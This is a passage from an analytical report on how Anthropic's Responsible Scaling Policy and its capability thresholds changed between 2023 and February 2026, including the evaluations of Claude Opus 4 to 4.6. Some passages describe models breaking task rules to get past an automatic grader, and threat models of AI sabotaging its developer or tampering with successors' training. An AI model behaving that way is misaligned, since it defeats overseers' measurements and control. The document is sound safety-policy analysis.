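Anthropic gave one reason for withdrawing the promise, which was that keeping it would make the policy needlessly complex, since thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The 2023 promise assumed that dangers would arrive in steps, so that a company could finish defining one level before its models reached the level below. If weapons and research abilities develop at different speeds, there may be no single moment when a model reaches ASL-3, and no obvious set of dangers that belongs to ASL-4.

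The four thresholds support this, because sorting them into two complete levels would be artificial. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that is in neither ASL-3 standard, while AI R&D-5 may need security beyond ASL-4.

But the argument shows only that the old wording was awkward. Anthropic could have planned just as far ahead by promising to define the next threshold in a domain, and the tests for it, before training a model past any existing one. Safeguards also still came in numbered levels, so Anthropic needed to know when ASL-3 would stop being enough, and it could have kept a deadline for working that out.

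Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is broader than the old promise in one way, because a review prompted by a weapons threshold might lead Anthropic to add one for cyberattacks. In the body of the policy, Anthropic agreed to add any thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient, and to check that the model was far enough below them. Its rules for ASL-3 made that check a condition for training and deploying models above a threshold that required ASL-3 safeguards.

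The new promise is weaker in other ways. It covers thresholds but not the tests for them, and Anthropic could decide that the list needs no additions. In October 2024, Anthropic had also promised to update its list for additional risks once a model reached the checkpoint for software tasks. Version 2.1 drops that promise and only requires Anthropic to begin testing for such risks at that point.

The difference would be greatest if a model in training were about to cross the CBRN-4 threshold. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have to define ASL-5 and its warning signs before continuing. Under version 2.1, it has to describe the safeguards for CBRN-4 and consider which capabilities would make them inadequate, but it doesn't have to write tests for those capabilities into the policy. If it finds no capabilities to add, it can continue training without a next threshold.

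### The dispute in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, about seven weeks after version 2.1 took effect. On release day, Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because it was treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. This was a poor answer because Anthropic still promised ASL-4 thresholds in that revision, and its own changelog shows that it decided in March 2025 to drop the older commitment.

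After publication, Anthropic gave a better response, saying that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to its article but maintained that the 2023 promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which were not in the policy. One critic who had repeated online that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 withdrew the claim and apologized after someone replied citing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. That reply was only half right, because AI R&D-4 does not require ASL-4 safeguards.

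Both sides relied on an ambiguity in the word "define". In the detailed passages of the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to specify ASL-4 capabilities and tests. It had specified the capabilities by the time it released Opus 4. It also had tests, and in the model's system card, the report on its testing, it listed a suite of AI research tasks that included time series forecasting and training a language model. But it published that list with the finished model, while the 2023 policy required it to define the next level in the policy itself before training resumed.

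The shorter wording, that Anthropic would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", supports a stronger complaint. Even in 2023, an ASL was mainly the name of a set of safety measures, so defining ASL-4 could mean writing down its safeguards, which Anthropic had not done.

Anthropic could also have argued that the promise was not yet due. It applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution and wrote at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them. This argument is weak, because the company had designed the 2023 tests to trigger somewhat before a model became dangerous. It had promised to stop and define ASL-4 when it was uncertain whether a model had reached ASL-3.

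The timing looks bad for Anthropic. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, it acknowledged a real possibility that its next models would need ASL-3 protections. It therefore withdrew the promise when it had good reason to think the promise would soon apply. That does not prove it withdrew the promise to clear the way for Opus 4. The new thresholds met much of the promise about ASL-4, so Anthropic would have had less to gain from dropping it than the headlines suggested.

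Obsolete's charge that the company had retreated quietly is also only partly fair, because Anthropic had disclosed the decision, though in a place where few people would look. Obsolete first reported that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, then added that a linked document showing the revisions discussed it. A reader commented that the withdrawal was in the changelog at the end of version 2.1.

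Obsolete also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, noting that changes require board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process makes careless changes less likely, but it does not stop the company from dropping a promise shortly before keeping it becomes burdensome. Obsolete accepted that a safety plan should change with new information, but wanted Anthropic to distinguish clarifications from broken commitments and flag important changes more clearly.

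Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that Anthropic had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He also thought that openly breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. By that measure, Anthropic did better in March 2025 than in the previous October. But it had now given up on defining ASL-5 before training a model that needed ASL-4, the part of the promise it had not begun to fulfil.

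## Testing models against the new thresholds, May 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic first had to act on one of its named thresholds in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not show that the model fell below CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. By February 2026, its newer models were so close to the AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 thresholds that Anthropic struggled to tell whether they had crossed them.

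### Claude Opus 4 and the lower weapons threshold

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, the company decided to protect its next leading model to the ASL-3 standard whether or not tests would show a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice in running them.

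The main evidence on Opus 4 came from a controlled trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

People in the control group scored 25% on average. Those with Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic measured "uplift" as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score, which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

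Anthropic's threat analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 and the point of significant extra risk at 5. Opus 4's uplift in the trial was 2.53. Anthropic decided this was too close to 2.8 to rule out CBRN-3, even though it was below the limit.

That caution was sensible, because such a small trial can't establish much. Each average has a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If those ranges express uncertainty about the averages, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50% against 38%) to about 6.3 (76% against 12%), which includes both marks. The upper mark was also badly placed, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. However, Anthropic also had an alternative mark based on raw scores.

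The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks that the model attempted alone, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability and one above 80% as a sign that the model had it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. That was one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, although Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable.

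Anthropic followed its policy of counting mixed evidence of this kind against the developer. It said it might return the model to ASL-2 after further study. By November 2025 it no longer described the safeguards as provisional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports scores above 80% on both virology tasks and attributes the ASL-3 protections to the model's demonstrated capabilities.

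### How much the biology tests measured

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. The research group pointed out that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area. Epoch made an exception for a hard set of virology questions with images, on which human experts average 22%. But Anthropic called that test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts.

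They used the word in different senses. Opus 4.5 later answered 48% of those questions correctly, so the test could still show which of two models was better, though it can't show that a model is safe once every new model beats the experts.

Anthropic also conceded that a written plan is a poor substitute for a real attack, which takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. It used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test results, and paid for longer studies of how much laboratory skill matters. Even so, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited Anthropic with a human uplift trial and listed none for six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

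CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of this evidence concerns biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company. A model whose danger lay mainly in helping with chemical weapons could therefore have crossed the threshold without Anthropic's own tests showing it.

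### The ASL-3 safeguards in practice

The new deployment safeguards mainly address universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would need long, repeated help, so it was less concerned about someone extracting a single fact. It trained separate language models to scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first these filters covered only biological weapons.

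Anthropic's later monitoring and quick fixes followed the plans it had published in October 2024. It aimed to repair weaknesses within days or weeks, and it paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before release, and Anthropic said it had identified ways to fix them. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some filters for legitimate scientific work.

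Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed access to the model weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. About 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% range that the policy expected.

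### Version 2.2 and insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that the model would have to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still applies the standard to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. The standard no longer covers any insider working for a state, or "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Previously, Anthropic had made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

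In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify the broader protection. For CBRN-3, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, it worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which does not usually require anyone to steal the weights.

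The argument about numbers is weak because a single employee could steal the weights and publish them, giving everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic's activation report describes theft as a way to get the persistent, unrestricted access covered by its threat model.

The word "sophisticated" is also misleading, since the definition depends on access, not skill. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on the relevant machines counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore still covers only the insiders least able to steal the weights. If theft matters little at AI R&D-4, it is hard to see why Anthropic made a security standard one of its two requirements at that threshold.

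Anthropic called this a minor revision. Changing a requirement just before having to meet it looks bad, but there is no evidence that Opus 4 would have failed under the earlier wording. The new controls, particularly the need for a second person's approval, also obstruct insiders to some extent. Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the release, which it had not done in October 2024 when it dropped the deadline for defining ASL-4.

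### The AI research tests run out

Most of Anthropic's tests for AI R&D-4 are "rule-out" tests. A model that does badly on one probably can't replace a junior researcher, but doing well means only that the test can't rule out that ability.

In May 2025, these tests still worked. Opus 4 remained below most of the marks, often by a wide margin. Six months later, Opus 4.5 had reached most of them:

| Test | Rule-out mark | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
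|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 100 times | 73 times | 252 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 3 times | 16.5 times |
| Writing software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.975 |
| Building a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex cases) | 90% | 9% | 69% |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's own staff | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 |

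Some of these figures are the best of several runs, so they show what a model can do at least once, not what it does reliably. Anthropic concluded that the suite containing the first four tests was saturated or nearly saturated, and no longer useful for ruling out AI R&D-4. The compiler task was the main exception. Anthropic estimated that a human would need about 40 hours to reach its mark, much longer than for most of the other tasks.

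Scores could mislead in other ways. Opus 4 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7 on the small research projects, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned the prompts for Sonnet. In two other versions of the code-speed test, the testing software repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements. Recent models often responded by breaking the rules of the task, and the automatic grader did not always reject the result. Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable measures of skill.

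Even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could do a junior researcher's job, because most of the tasks take an expert hours, while a junior researcher has to work for weeks, choose what to try next and cooperate with colleagues. Anthropic predicted that leading models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, but would still fail at longer ones.

### Asking the staff

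Anthropic therefore relied more on its employees' opinions. For Opus 4, it asked four researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher, and none thought it could. For Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, kept notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them.

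None of the 18 participants thought that Opus 4.5 had crossed AI R&D-4, although two described it, with significant reservations, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. Half estimated that it at least doubled their productivity. Participants said it was very good at clearly specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the wider goal.

Anthropic had decided that the survey would count as evidence against crossing the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below 3 times. The median was 2 times, but the mean was 3.2. Using the median was reasonable, since a few very high estimates can distort a mean, but the model would not have met this condition if Anthropic had used the mean. The other condition was lenient, since it would have been met even if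 eight of the company's most experienced users had said that the model could do the job.

These employees probably know a junior researcher's job better than any outside tester. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and a trial of a few hours doesn't directly test whether the model can work independently for weeks. Anthropic called the survey an initial, qualitative measure and expected to change it.

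Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after surveying 16 staff. By then, most of the automated tests had saturated. According to the LessWrong critique *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on the code-speed test with an experimental setup, exceeding the mark of 100. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

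Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The remaining evidence concerned judgement, cooperation and persistence over several weeks, for which Anthropic had no automated test.

### Sabotage reports without a declaration

Anthropic was already securing its leading models to the ASL-3 standard, so the main extra work for a model that crossed AI R&D-4 would have been the affirmative case about misaligned goals.

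By October 2025, Anthropic had already finished a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions (Anthropic, 2025). Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the policy did not require the report. METR and an internal team that challenges Anthropic's safety arguments both reviewed the report.

A month later, when it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a similar sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It said this would let it comply with its policy without making difficult decisions about borderline cases. Deciding whether a model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 still takes judgement, but it is much easier than deciding whether a model can do a person's whole job.

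This was a good solution for later models, but it did not cover Opus 4.5 itself. Anthropic thought it could make at least as strong a case for that model as for Opus 4. It cited a preliminary audit that had found less misaligned behaviour and the safeguards it had added since Opus 4, but it did not carry out the full analysis. It also thought that models with very effective supporting software "may not be very far away" from AI R&D-4. Because the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, a strict reader could have argued that the affirmative case was already due.

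Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, a few days after releasing the model. The report corrected Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which had described the promise as covering all future models that exceeded Opus 4.5, instead of only frontier models.

Writing the report early gave Anthropic most of the protection that AI R&D-4 called for. If Anthropic had also declared the threshold crossed, it would have had to confirm that the model was far enough below AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. Outsiders would also have learned that Anthropic thought its models could replace junior researchers.

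### CBRN-4 and a near miss

The evidence on CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programs, changed in a similar way. Anthropic considered it easy to decide whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. An outside expert found that the model could help specialists in at least one area but was no real improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. It had decided in advance to treat either an uplift of more than 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, as an important signal. The uplift was 1.97, and participants who used the model averaged 5.8 critical failures. With the control group's score unchanged, the uplift would have reached 2 if the assisted group's average score had risen from 0.668 to about 0.678.

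An earlier trial with Opus 4 had found an uplift of 1.82, with 8.4 critical failures. Participants in that trial had two days, while those in the later one had four, and the extra time helped both the control group and the group using the model. The rise in average scores from 0.498 to 0.668 therefore overstates the difference between the models. Anthropic compared each model's group with the control group from the same trial, which gives a much smaller improvement.

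Other results were mixed. Opus 4.5 did somewhat better than human experts on a set of bioinformatics questions but stayed below the rule-out mark on three of six tasks in computational biology. An expert who questioned it for two days thought some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats were credible, which had not been true of earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.

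Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the same document that current models were "significantly far away" from the threshold, as it had written about Opus 4 in May.

In May, Anthropic said it could not rule out CBRN-3, partly because of an uplift of 2.53 against a limit of 2.8. In November, it ruled out CBRN-4 despite a result even closer to the limit for that threshold. One reason for the difference was that Anthropic considered the CBRN-4 limits highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Another was that its caution about CBRN-3 had rested on several other worrying results.

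But the consequences of caution also differed. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4. If it had treated Opus 4.5 as having crossed CBRN-4, it would have expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had never specified. There is no evidence that this affected its decision, but a company has less freedom to be cautious when it has not prepared the next set of protections.

### Cyberattacks without a threshold

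Opus 4.5 also improved at cyberattacks, for which the policy had no threshold. It solved 82% of a set of public hacking challenges on the first attempt, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had recently disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a state. The attackers had used AI to automate part of the work.

Anthropic said it had not set a threshold for cyber capabilities because it doubted that a single cyberattack could do enough harm to meet its definition of catastrophe. It continued to test for these capabilities and add protections, and said it might have to reconsider as models improved. It also stopped informally describing cyber dangers as "ASL-3" or "ASL-4", as it had in earlier system cards, because the policy had no such levels for cyber.

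### Worn-out tests and unclear definitions

Two problems made these decisions difficult. The first was that tests stopped measuring the abilities that mattered. Opus 4.5 saturated the short programming tasks, and some biology tasks had leaked into training data or the published literature, so a model could score well by looking up or remembering an answer. Better tests can solve this problem. Anthropic could set month-long research projects, for example, although they would cost more and take longer to grade.

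Second, the thresholds' definitions did not settle the case. Suppose Anthropic gave a model a junior researcher's job for three months and recorded everything it did. The model finishes its projects to the usual standard, but a colleague has to correct its priorities once a week. Junior researchers need supervision too, so it is unclear whether the model has "fully" automated the job, and more measurements would not resolve this.

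It is also unclear how much a model's supporting software should count toward the threshold. Most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the supporting software contributed most to their productivity. A model that cannot replace a researcher by itself might therefore be able to with better software. The policy took into account widely accessible software improvements but not surprising ones, so Anthropic had to decide which kind an improvement was.

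AI R&D-4 had both problems, but the definition was the more serious one for CBRN-4. Anthropic described the threshold as raising a second-tier state program to the level of a first-tier one. It said it had limited knowledge of such programs, partly because the information is restricted, and did not know how to translate the relevant abilities into real-world risk. Even if the uplift of 1.97 were exact, it would not show whether a government's scientists could now match the best in the world. Similarly, Opus 4.5 scored 52% on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 14% for biologists with PhDs, but Anthropic did not know what score should cause concern.

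### Outside judgements on the Opus 4.6 decision

The nonprofit METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with automated research. Anthropic argued there that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research of any kind was very low because the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* showed that, with most tests saturated, this claim depended mainly on the answers of 16 employees to the staff survey. METR also had its own evidence, including estimates of how long a software task various Claude models could complete.

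In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a future Opus 5. In an earlier part of his review, he was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release on the basis of a staff survey after its tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

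Anthropic largely conceded the point about its tests. It planned to build better ones but expected to rely more on expert judgement, as it already did in biology, and it offered the sabotage reports so that less would depend on a disputed finding. Offering these reports works for AI R&D-4 because the required safeguard was mostly a document that Anthropic could write in advance. Anthropic had no equivalent for CBRN-4, where it promised more work on threat models, tests and safeguards. Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, it replaced the thresholds altogether.

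## February 2026: safety levels dropped for future models

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic kept AI Safety Levels only as names for protections already in use. It set four thresholds for more capable models but tied none of them to a higher level. It also stopped promising to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

### What remained of the levels

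Anthropic covered the safety levels in one paragraph, Appendix B. "ASL-3" still means the kind of filters, access controls and security measures it first applied to Claude Opus 4. For future capabilities, Anthropic wrote that specific lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". It preferred to describe the argument a developer should make about the risk from its systems and the attackers that argument should cover.

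This reason fits the 2023 policy better than the later versions. In October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with required results, and it never published a list for ASL-4. In 2026 it gave up its plan to write the ASL-4 standard.

Numbered levels remained only in Anthropic's security recommendations. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4, a level on a scale that RAND, an American research organization, published for protecting model weights. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by states and equates it with the security standard that Anthropic used to call ASL-4 but never defined.

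### From required safeguards to a strong argument

Earlier versions required a named standard of protection for any model that crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, the developer should instead make a "strong argument" that the model will not make a particular kind of catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic lists measures that such an argument will probably need, but a developer could use others. A developer with weak filters, for example, might offer the model only to a few vetted laboratories and argue that this was enough.

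Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It thought the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until third parties do so, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's arguments.

The burden of proof also changed. Since October 2024, Anthropic had treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, which is why Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0 has no such rule, so doubt alone no longer has a fixed consequence. Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and the threshold for automated research applies once Anthropic determines that a model has the ability.

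### The four thresholds

Anthropic set out the thresholds in a table with one column for its own plans and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. In shortened form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons:** significant help to people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
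| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| **High-stakes sabotage:** trusted, moderately autonomous systems that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
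| **Automated research in key domains:** replacing or dramatically accelerating large, top-tier research teams | Security research, complete records of AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments about state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

The threshold for non-novel weapons replaces CBRN-3 and is somewhat narrower. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic also removed its earlier passage on cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for either change, but suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

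The weapon must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", a condition that CBRN-3 did not include. How many weapons this excludes depends on what "catastrophic" means. Anthropic elsewhere reserves the word for harms such as existential threats, and in that sense hardly any weapon that a beginner could make would count. But the threshold for novel weapons concerns damage far beyond "past catastrophes such as COVID-19", so the word must also cover some smaller harms.

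At this threshold, the industry recommendation is weaker on security than Anthropic's own practice. It suggests precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights, roughly what ASL-2 provided, while ASL-3 security also protects against organized criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously, so separating the two columns makes little practical difference here.

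The threshold for novel weapons replaced CBRN-4. It covers more attackers, because a moderately resourced team with expert help can count even without state support. But it requires far greater damage, which makes it harder to test. Anthropic had struggled to work out what its trials with biologists implied about state programs. It would now have to judge whether a model could help produce something much worse than a pandemic that killed millions, with no past case for comparison. The threshold covers a narrow subject, but its condition about damage is as broad as the one in the 2023 guess at ASL-4, which also mentioned millions of deaths.

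The new sabotage threshold again required a general judgement of a model's autonomy. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Anthropic was most concerned about models working inside AI companies, because these models might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

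Whether a system crosses this threshold depends partly on how a developer uses it. A model might cross it at a company that lets it edit training code with little supervision, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions. A developer could therefore get back below the threshold by taking away the model's access. This was not true of the earlier thresholds, which concerned only what a model could do.

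The sabotage threshold covers models that abuse their developer's trust without escaping, whereas the 2023 policy's treatment of autonomy focused on models that could escape and survive on the internet. The threshold also addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that the 2024 version contained almost nothing about models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic gave no test for "moderate capacity", but sabotage only has to be plausible, so a company that uses its models heavily would find it hard to deny that they qualify.

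Anthropic thought the argument that sabotage is unlikely could be simple at first and rest mainly on what a model cannot do. As models improve, the developer would need other evidence, such as tight limits on their access, close monitoring, and signs that they are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic itself plans only to report on these matters at this threshold. The previous version required Anthropic to make an affirmative case, once a model could replace a junior researcher, that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic no longer commits to producing that case, although its reports may contain some of the same analysis. The new reporting duty may apply to models much less capable than a junior researcher, but Anthropic can fulfil it even if it reports that the risk is high.

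The threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. In 2023, complete automation of scientific research was one of the two signs that a system might rank above ASL-4.

For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This is essentially the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, which it was finding hard to rule out. It chose AI research because models are probably strongest there, because other fields are harder to assess, and because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. A model that could run a weapons laboratory but was mediocre at machine learning would fit the description without crossing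 this threshold. Anthropic said it might make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds.

### What a threshold obliges Anthropic to do

The middle column of the table lists the plans Anthropic expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. Anthropic calls the industry recommendations its "north star" and promises to promote them by example, research and lobbying, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

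The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers prevent serious misuse even by their own chief executives. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Such records might reveal an executive's misuse of a model without stopping it.

Some of these plans come partly from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic wrote in the table that it "will" achieve several of these goals, but elsewhere it called them public targets, not hard commitments. It promised to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals merely because it had missed them.

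Suppose a new model could help a team of experts make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic's security could stop criminals but not a determined state. Under version 2.2, the model would probably have crossed CBRN-4. Anthropic would then have had to specify the missing safeguards and put them in place before releasing the model, or find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. The only way around this would have been to invoke its exception for cases where competitors were reckless.

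Under version 3.0, Anthropic would extend its filters to the relevant kinds of research, send recommendations to policymakers, and disclose that its security fell short of its own recommendations. It could then release the model if it concluded that the benefits justified the risk. The threshold still determines what Anthropic must do and explain, but it no longer blocks the release.

Most of the explanation goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risks, and assesses the overall danger. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly discuss how that model changes the assessment.

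One procedure became stricter. Both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. Previously, Anthropic only had to inform them.

In Appendix A, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

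In a close race, neither promise would require Anthropic to wait if two of its three nearest rivals had excellent protections and the third had none. "Highly capable" refers only to models that meet the automated-research threshold, so Anthropic makes no promise to delay a model because of its weapons knowledge or capacity for sabotage. GovAI thought it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plans.

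The earlier policy's requirements were also conditional, because it made an exception for reckless competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and will adopt the stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to society depends on every developer, so a careful company that stops development while others continue may leave the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but wanted to prepare for it.

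Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

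Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution when it was unsure they were needed, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

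Finally, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the higher requirements. It had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, but cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the security level meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the intention of the policy.

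These reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguity is a good reason to expect less from a threshold as a public warning, but the new thresholds are no clearer than the old ones, and "moderate capacity" for subterfuge may be harder to test than any earlier threshold. Version 3.0 mainly makes less depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The point about SL5 is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic recommends only roughly SL4 security, even for automated research. SL4 might still be too slow or expensive for one company to reach alone, but RAND's remark about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible.

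GovAI reported a further reason for the change. Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive could matter in close calls such as the one over Claude Opus 4.5 and CBRN-4. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could have called that model dangerous with much milder consequences for itself.

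### The dispute over the pause

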